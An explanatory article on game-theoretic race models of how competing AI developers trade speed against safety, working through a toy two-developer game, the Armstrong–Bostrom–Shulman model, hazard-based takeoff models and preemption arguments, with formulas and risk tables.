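# Race models of how much competing AI developers invest in safety

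## What is a race model, and what question does it answer?

A race model is a mathematical game in which rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI) each choose between speed and safety, and arriving first is worth more than arriving later. Safety effort is the time, staff or computing power a developer devotes to lowering the chance of a catastrophe instead of going faster. Researchers use race models to work out how much safety effort rivals will choose when each must take the others' choices into account.

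The choice has changed as AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. A developer can use this automated labour for capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, or for alignment research, which makes them pursue what their developers intend. A developer that puts labour into alignment may have a rival that is putting the same amount into capabilities.

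In late 2026 several developers were nearly level, and many of the people in charge wanted a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, described every company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). A very small game is enough to show how people who would all prefer to go slower could still need a public campaign to do it.

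### A race with two developers and two choices

In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and if both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If there is no catastrophe, the winner receives 100 points and the other developer receives 20, because it can still sell its product. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Its probability is 5 percent if the winner was careful and 30 percent if the winner was fast.

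A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Where chance plays a part, it is the average over the possible results. If both developers are careful, each has an equal chance of getting 100 or 20 points in a safe world, which averages 60. The world stays safe 95 percent of the time, so each developer's payoff is 57. If both are fast, the world stays safe only 70 percent of the time, so each payoff is 42. If only one is fast, its payoff is 70 percent of 100, or 70, and its careful rival's is 70 percent of 20, or 14.

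| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | A 57, B 57 | A 14, B 70 |
| A fast | A 70, B 14 | A 42, B 42 |

If B is careful, A gets 57 by being careful too and 70 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 14 by being careful and 42 by being fast. A does better by being fast in both cases, and the game is the same for B, so both go fast. This is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both developers end up with 42 when they could have had 57 by both being careful, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent instead of 5, even though neither made a mistake or misjudged the danger.

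Suppose both are careful and A switches to fast. A is now certain to win, which moves 38 expected points from B to A. The switch also raises the danger by 25 percentage points, which destroys 30 of the 120 points at stake, 25 of them A's and 5 of them B's. A therefore expects a net gain of 13 points from switching, because A does not count B's loss of 43.

Economists call this kind of effect on others, which the person deciding ignores, an externality. The 5 points of extra danger to B are a hazard externality. The 38 points are a transfer, since A gains exactly what B loses, but they are A's whole motive for switching. To judge the result, economists imagine a social planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. If the planner counts only the two developers, their combined total is 114 when both are careful and 84 in every other case. The gap is wider if the planner also counts the public,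 who stand to lose in a catastrophe but have no move in the game.

Small changes to the numbers can change the outcome. If fast work carries a 50 percent risk, a developer that works fast against a careful rival gets only 50 points, less than the 57 it would get by being careful too, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual speed remains one as well, because a developer that turns careful alone loses the race without making anyone safer, and gets 10 points instead of 30. Which equilibrium results depends on what each developer expects of the other. Raising the runner-up's reward from 20 to 50 has much the same effect, even with the risk of fast work back at 30 percent.

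### From patent races to AI

Economists developed most of the methods behind these models between 1979 and 1987 to study firms racing for a patent. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for research that finishes at a random date. Spending more makes an early finish more likely, and the first firm to finish wins the prize. Adding firms makes the expected discovery date earlier, even though each firm spends less. Each firm also spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning.

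In Loury's model, however, firms cannot pull ahead of one another. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such models hardly describe a race, because a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery. They let that chance grow with experience. A firm with a tiny head start could then drive its rival out, provided that the two could not both make a profit by staying in and the rival had no way to jump ahead. The follower could jump ahead if research had several stages, or if the leader saw what the follower was doing only after a delay. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader in their main model tries harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes.

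Whether racers do too much research depends on how much the loser gets. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) compares two cases with the same two firms. When the winner takes everything, each firm chooses an effort of 0.167, about twice the 0.085 they would choose if they acted as one. When the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, each firm chooses 0.073, though 0.129 would be best for the pair, because each firm's work also benefits its rival. Counting only the firms' returns can also mislead. Doraszelski cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56 percent a year to society and 25 percent to the innovator. A race for an ordinary invention may therefore waste the firms' money but still benefit the public by producing the invention sooner.

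Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied race models to AI in 2013 and added the possibility of catastrophe. The loser of a patent race wastes its research budget but survives, whereas in an AI race the winner's failure can ruin the loser too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that research creates a common risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A developer that falls behind therefore still has something to lose, which gives it a reason for restraint that patent racers never had. But it can no longer protect itself just by being careful.

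### How danger builds up over time

The toy game treats catastrophe as a single chance event. Development takes months or years, so models that follow it through time use a hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how to convert a hazard into a probability. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months matters only if catastrophe has not already occurred. The same hazard over five years would give about 45 percent.

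Hazard can come from two sources. One is having a system of a given power in use at all. Gan calls this state hazard, and it accumulates for as long as the system is in use. The other is the step up to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. This step hazard accumulates with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and illustrates state risk with asteroids, which are more likely to hit the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them. All the risk in the toy game is step risk, since it occurs only when the winner arrives.

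Speed affects the two kinds of danger differently, but slowing down doesn't automatically reduce either. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Moving faster then shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. This lowers the total risk if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, but if it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If the danger instead comes from each new step, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, taking the same steps later leaves the odds unchanged, and only skipping some of them would lower the risk. The 2025 version of the paper adds that once any risky technology exists, standing still is not safe either.

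Racing is usually considered dangerous because protection takes time to develop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve over time, however fast the dangerous technology advances. Speeding up only the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. Gan models the same idea as a stock of safety knowledge that reduces both the hazard from new capability steps and the hazard from existing systems. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A pause in capability research stops the danger from new steps, while the danger from existing systems continues but falls as knowledge grows. In Gan's calibration, without this learning, even developers acting together would see no reason to slow down. The claim that racing is dangerous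 therefore depends on the assumption that somebody would use the extra months to learn about safety.

### What the models vary

Later models change the toy game in a few ways, and their disagreements usually trace back to one of these changes. The first is what developers choose. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose a speed at every moment, from zero to the maximum, while safety advances at a constant rate regardless of that speed. Gan's developers choose once what share of their computing power goes to capability research, and the share for safety research is fixed at 5 percent. In both models a developer becomes safer by going slower. A model in which developers invest staff or computing power directly in safety can give different results.

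The prize is the extra reward for arriving first or leading, and it is worth 80 points in the toy game. In that game, any advantage in speed guarantees the prize. Under Gan's softer rule, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning by a fixed factor. With Gan's numbers, a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. The decisiveness of the race is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If it is zero, the winner is random and going faster doesn't improve a developer's chances.

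Models also differ on who is harmed when a company's unsafe choices end in disaster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company game in which an unsafe round moves a company forward by 1.5 units and a safe round by 1. Unsafe rounds raise a company's risk of losing everything it has won, but its rival keeps its own winnings. Because each company bears only its own risk, the game has no hazard externality. Studying it can therefore reveal much more about appetite for risk than about a danger that everybody shares.

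Race models also differ in what each player can see. A and B choose without seeing each other's choice, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model observe each other's progress and can respond to it. A firm thinking of speeding up therefore has to consider what its rival will do next. It can also make threats, or hold back as long as its rival does, neither of which is possible in a game with a single simultaneous move.

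### Consequences, not forecasts

A race model shows what follows from its assumptions, which can refute loose arguments. The toy game shows that developers may take large risks without being reckless or misunderstanding those risks, because A and B know the exact odds and race anyway. It also shows that competition does not always lead to a race, since changing one number made mutual care stable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly concludes that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on technical matters.

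The probability of catastrophe is an input to race models, so they cannot estimate it. Gan presents the paper's numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The baseline takes its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also sets the decisiveness of the race to a value at which developers put half their computing power into capability research, so citing the model as evidence that real developers do this would be circular.

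How a model simplifies the players also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players, meant to represent the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be competing. It also takes the speed of safety learning as given and equal for both players, although developers can pay to change it.

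Real people may not behave as the equilibrium predicts. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested Harris and Vickers's patent race model and found only limited support for it. Tied competitors did invest more near the finish. But leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly.

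## What does the original model of an AI race predict?

The toy game gave both developers the same ability and only two speeds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) allow any number of developers, who can differ in their ability to build AI and can choose any level of safety. They assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that building it first is worth a great deal, and ask how much safety developers will give up to be first.

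### Teams, scores and enmity

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins and completes its AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in catastrophe. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The risk of catastrophe is then 80 percent.

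A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins and its AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe success than its own. (This e is not the constant in the hazard formula.) At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with e = 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a catastrophe. At e = 1, the two are equally bad. A purely commercial loss counts as enmity, even if there is no hatred between the teams. In the toy game, the winner got 100 points and the runner-up 20, which is an enmity of 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory.

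Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, drawn independently, with every value equally likely. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that abandons all its precautions adds one point to its score, which equals the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap if μ is 5.

The teams choose their safety levels once, and Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium. A team that reduces its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but if it was going to win anyway, it has only made its victory more dangerous. This second effect can keep safety above zero. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, argues that a team spending nothing on safety is trying to take over a world that will be worth nothing. Such a team would often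 prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable. How the two effects balance depends on what the teams know.

### When nobody knows anyone's capability

In the simplest case, teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

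Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore seε/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, the added risk multiplied by the probability that the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

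s = μ / (en)

or total safety if μ is at least en.

With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time and the AI works half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.5. The abstract describes each team as taking "the correct amount of safety precautions", but that amount is correct only as a response to the other team's choice.

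### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability x can choose its safety level accordingly, so s becomes a function, s(x). Armstrong and colleagues reason that a more capable team must end up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better by discarding some of its capability. The most capable team therefore always wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals have capability below x.

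If the team trims its safety by ε, the cost is ε multiplied by that probability. The gain comes from passing rivals who are slightly more capable, and a small cut passes more of them than one might expect. Stronger teams in this equilibrium are also more careful, so their scores lie closer together than their capabilities do. If safety rises by half a point for each point of capability, a cut of ε takes a team past rivals who are up to 2ε more capable. In general the distance is ε/(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The extra chance of winning is then

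(n − 1) × x^(n−2) / μ^(n−1) × ε / (1 − s′).

Multiplying this by s × e and setting it equal to the cost makes most of the terms cancel, leaving

s × e × (n − 1) / (1 − s′) = x.

A straight line solves this equation:

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams with full enmity, safety is half of capability. Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win and have more to lose from a catastrophe.

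Even so, the strongest possible team, with x = μ, is no more careful than a team that knows nothing. Its safety is μ/(en − e + 1), and the denominator is at least en when enmity is at most 1. Teams that learn they are weak cut corners on safety because, with little chance of winning, they have little to lose. Stronger teams then cut corners to stay ahead of them. So telling every team its own capability can never make this race safer.

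### When everyone knows every capability

With full public information, only the two most capable teams matter. Call the capability gap between them Δ, and suppose the leader has chosen safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worth it when s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition:

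s = Δ / e

or total safety if the gap is at least e. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25, and its victory carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

This explains why the runner-up stays behind, but not why the leader can't be more cautious. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain the latter in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The runner-up's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's, which makes their scores equal in a close race. The leader still wins, but would lose if it took any more precautions. With full enmity, the runner-up takes no precautions. Since it never builds its AI, its lack of precautions does harm only by putting pressure on the leader.

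### The risk in numbers

The overall risk is the average of 1 − s over all the winners, or all the gaps, that chance might produce.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk at low μ | Risk at high μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | 0, once μ reaches en |
| Own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n], once μ reaches en − e + 1 |
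| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)μ^n], once μ reaches e |

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks of catastrophe.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Own capability only | Every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
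| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, teams without information choose a safety level of 0.5. Teams that know only their own capability choose a safety level of half that capability. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3. With public information, the winner's safety equals the gap between the two teams' capabilities, which also averages 1/3. When μ doubles to 2, the average gap doubles to 2/3, but average safety under public information rises only to 0.58, because safety can't exceed 1 even when the gap does.

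### Skill against risk-taking

Raising μ lowers the risk, or leaves it at zero, whatever the teams know, because a small cut in safety seldom changes who wins when capabilities are widely spread. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so the slightest cut in safety wins the race and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little, though they concede that the technology largely determines μ.

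Policy can still affect how far apart the developers are. Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if everyone could use the same algorithms or source code, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, and the final stages of the race would be closer. In this model, a closer race corresponds to a lower μ, which increases the danger.

### Enmity

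Lower enmity reduces the risk because losing is less bad for a team. When teams know nothing or know everything, the risk depends only on n and the ratio of μ to e, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling μ. For example, two teams under public information face the same 42 percent risk with e = 1 and μ = 2 as with e = 0.5 and μ = 1.

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk much less when each team knows only its own capability, as when developers keep their progress secret. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk only from 67 to 56 percent, and the formula still gives 33 percent when enmity is barely above zero. A very weak team has little chance of winning anyway, so it gives up almost nothing by cutting safety, and even a slight preference for winning makes it do so. Slightly stronger teams then cut their own safety rather than lose to a more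 reckless team, and so on up the capability scale.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. They add that friendlier teams might also agree to leave the equilibrium. Bostrom suggests that developers hold stock in one another, so that each gains from a rival's success. Bova and colleagues extend the model with a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits, which has an effect like reducing enmity.

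### The number of teams

Extra teams increase the danger under public information. They also increase it when teams know nothing, unless μ is high enough for every team to choose total safety anyway. When teams know nothing, cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. The cut endangers the 1/n chance of winning that the team already had, which shrinks as rivals enter. Under public information, the extra teams share the same range of capabilities, so the average gap between the top two, μ/(n + 1), gets smaller.

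When teams know only their own capability, adding a rival has two opposite effects. It makes a team of any given capability less careful, but it also makes the eventual winner likely to be more capable, and more capable teams are more careful. The second effect outweighs the first only when μ is high. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. At μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1 percent, whereas under public information the same change raises it from 10 percent to 22 percent.

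The reversal matters little in practice because it occurs only when the risk is already down to about 5 percent and the teams stay ignorant of one another. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone who split a team to exploit it would have to ensure that the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities. They favour mergers instead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find, using a different approach, that an industry divided among more firms puts more of its resources into speed.

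### Information

The model is best known for the claim, made in the abstract, that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. The formulas support the claim about a team's own capability, since learning it never lowers the risk and often raises it. But once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. With two teams, it raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent when e = 1 and μ = 2, lowers it from 56 to 42 percent when e = 0.5 and μ = 1, and makes no difference when e = 1 and μ = 1. The abstract therefore overstates the result. According to the body of the paper, public information can be safer when both enmity and μ are low.

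Whether public or private information is safer depends on μ because teams take risks in different circumstances. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ as capabilities spread out. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. With n teams, the chance of that falls much faster, in proportion to 1/μ^n. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, public information is therefore safer when μ is below about 1.7, and private information is safer above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that the comparison also depends on how reliably the stronger competitor wins.

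### The assumptions that do the work

When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in *AI & Society*, they added to the abstract that its results, if they hold in more realistic models, point to ways of making AI development safer. Five simplifications in the model bear on whether the results would hold.

In the model, each team sets its safety level once, and the race goes straight to equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might get there gradually, each cutting its precautions a little at a time in response to the others. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that a lab's investment in safety may change radically over time, and could rise a great deal if the lab's leaders came to believe that their current or near-term work threatened human survival. For this reason, the commenter doubted that knowing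 one's own progress is harmful. The doubt seems well founded, because a real lab that learns how far it has progressed may also learn how close the danger is, while a team in the model learns only how likely it is to win.

The model also assumes that the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption and replace it with a rule under which a higher score only improves the odds, much like the softer rule in Gan's model. As the race becomes more decisive, their results approach those of the 2013 model. As luck matters more, cutting safety helps a competitor less, and in the limit nobody takes any risk. They prove that when competitors know nothing, or know only their own capability, any risk that exists always rises with decisiveness, so the 2013 figures for those two cases are a worst case with respect to decisiveness.

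The original model assumes that only the winner's precautions affect the risk, which lowers the risk it predicts. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption to cover races in which both sides run dangerous tests along the way. A competitor's precautions then reduce the danger even when it loses, but most of that benefit goes to the winner, so each side invests less in safety. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 1, their formula for competitors without information halves equilibrium safety. Two teams with μ = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the risk would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

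If any team causes a catastrophe, every team gets a payoff of zero. Bova and colleagues note that this could happen without extinction, for example if a disaster led governments to ban the technology completely. Because the payoffs are equal, no team can fare better in a catastrophe than the rival that caused it. The model includes no payoffs for anyone outside the race.

Finally, the model assumes that safety only prevents catastrophe and that each point of safety lowers a team's score by a point. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the tradeoff is so neat. Customers might reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people over long periods might need to be safe in order to be useful. One reader replied that such cases matter less for strategy, because most of the value lies in changing situations where incentives discourage safety.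 That may be a good reason to study those situations first, but it doesn't show how common they are. If a precaution raised a team's score, the team would take it even with full enmity and a rival close behind.

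## Who bears the cost of a catastrophe, and does that restrain the racers?

In the 2013 model, a catastrophe leaves every team with nothing, yet closely matched teams still take large risks. Gan finds that the shared loss restrains developers only weakly, because each counts just a fraction of the danger it creates. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it doesn't restrain them at all. In other models, enough danger makes it stable for both sides to hold back. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what one player's restraint would change.

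### A race through the takeoff period

Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability is an index that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Three developers have equal computing power, which doubles every six months. Each divides this power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research only doubles the pace of that research. But AI helps with the research, so the same computing power achieves ten times as much at the end as at the start.

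A developer that puts half its computing power into capability research finishes in 18 months. The first half of the capability index takes about 15 months and the second about 3. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months. Halving that share of computing power delays the finish only to about 22 months, because growth in computing power makes up for much of the cut.

The hazard at any moment is

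(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the baseline, the extra knowledge that a slower developer has at each level outweighs its longer exposure to h.

Each developer tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + chance of winning × Π)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs. H is the industry's cumulative hazard, and each of N developers contributes one Nth of it when all go at the same speed. The second factor discounts the payoff by r = 0.25 percent for each month until the arrival date T. In the bracket, B is what the developer's business is worth even if a rival wins, and Π is the prize. In the baseline, Π is three times B, so the prize is half of everything the three developers have at stake. A catastrophe that starts with any one developer wipes out everything all three have at stake.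 The payoff does not include losses to the public.

### The hurdle for one more month

A developer accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe enough. Gan uses "hurdle" for the smallest cut in hazard that would make the developer accept the delay. Let M be the fall in cumulative hazard when all N developers arrive one month later, so an M of 1 percent means a fall of 0.01.

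Under a common rule, everyone slows down together. The developers gain the whole of M and lose r because their payoffs come later. Nobody's odds of winning change, so the rule should add another month whenever

M ≥ r.

A developer that decides alone delays only its own research, so the hazard falls by just M/N, while the developer still loses r. If speed had no effect on who wins the prize, the developer would accept the month when M/N ≥ r, which is the same as

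M ≥ Nr.

In a real contest, the delay also worsens the developer's odds. If κ is the decisiveness of the contest and all developers start level, a month's delay lowers the chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². The prize is worth Nπ times what the developer expects to end up with, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The worse odds therefore cost the developer a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. Adding r and multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

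M ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In the baseline, N is 3, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. A month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. The later arrival reduces the payoff by another 0.25 percent. To break even, the developer's own delay must therefore cut the hazard by 2.75 percent. Since its own delay provides only a third of M, M must be about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

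M is larger when developers move fast, so they slow down until M falls to their hurdle. The table shows where they stop slowing. Its third row describes developers that still compete for the prize but count all the danger their own research creates. The takeoff length in that row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
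|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule that is best for the developers as a group would almost completely halt capability research for nearly six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent, and the risk would still be 47 percent.

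### How much of the race is due to the prize?

Racing developers face a 75 percent risk, which is 69 percentage points more than developers face under a common rule. Gan divides this gap between the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, but each one's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the gap attributable to the contest. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders.

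The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs M to be three times as large to offset whatever it loses by delaying, including any drop in its odds of winning. Removing either force therefore undoes much of the other's effect.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then explains 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 44 percent. The hazard externality explains more than half on average.

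Part of that change occurs because Gan sets κ to match an assumed research share of 50 percent. When catastrophe is less likely, developers need less competitive pressure to reach that share, so the fitted contest is weaker. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, which implies a κ of about 0.01. A year's head start then multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers past the assumed 50 percent.

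The model therefore can't show how much real developers are racing for a prize. It supports only the claim that if they put half their computing power into capability research even though the danger is as great as in the baseline, impatience and the hazard externality are not enough to explain it. The predicted risk also depends heavily on κ, the decisiveness of the contest. If the contest were half as decisive, racing developers would put 8 percent of their computing power into research and face a 49 percent risk; if it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk.

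The racing hurdle helps identify policies that leave the incentive to race unchanged. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits them to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight, but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, a developer under the accord gains as much from going faster as it did before.

### How the danger can cancel out

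In Gan's model, a developer that slows down always removes some danger. Tan studies a later decision, in which two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability q, the AI is safe and produces a value V. The follower gets a share S of that value and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − q, the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

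Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears from the comparison. If S is below one half, a player prefers to lead when

V > I / [(1 − 2S)q].

Because D does not appear in this condition, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on it.

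Suppose that deploying costs 10, the AI has an even chance of being safe, the follower gets nothing, and a catastrophe costs each player 100. A player then prefers leading to following if the AI is worth more than 20, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the AI is worth more than 120. If it is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each player would rather lead. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the suicide region, because players there deploy despite expecting a loss. If the cost of a catastrophe rises from 100 to 1,000, the region widens to between 20 and 1,020.

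Greater danger can even speed up deployment if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, leading reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 10 points. In the example, that reduction offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the player would rather lead however little the AI is worth. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger this motive. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

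Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as its rival doesn't strike either. A more destructive war therefore makes striking first less attractive without making waiting any worse. Tan assumes that waiting offers no such protection in the AGI race, because the rival will deploy.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting at which AI safety researchers discussed whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Some said the choice was a prisoner's dilemma, while others argued that it was not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each player does better by making the same choice as the other. The name comes from two hunters who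 need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

The toy game is a prisoner's dilemma when fast work carries a 30 percent risk. It becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 43 percent, because a developer with a careful rival then does better by being careful too than by going fast.

A 2026 essay on LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, derives a general threshold for superintelligent AI. If neither side builds it, both get 0. A side that builds a safe AI first gains W, and the other loses W. If the AI is unsafe, both sides lose D ("doom"). If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first.

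Suppose the rival holds back. A player that builds alone expects qW − (1 − q)D, where q is again the chance that the AI is safe, and a player that also holds back gets 0. Holding back is better when (1 − q)D is greater than qW. Writing the risk of doom, 1 − q, on the left gives

risk of doom > W / (W + D).

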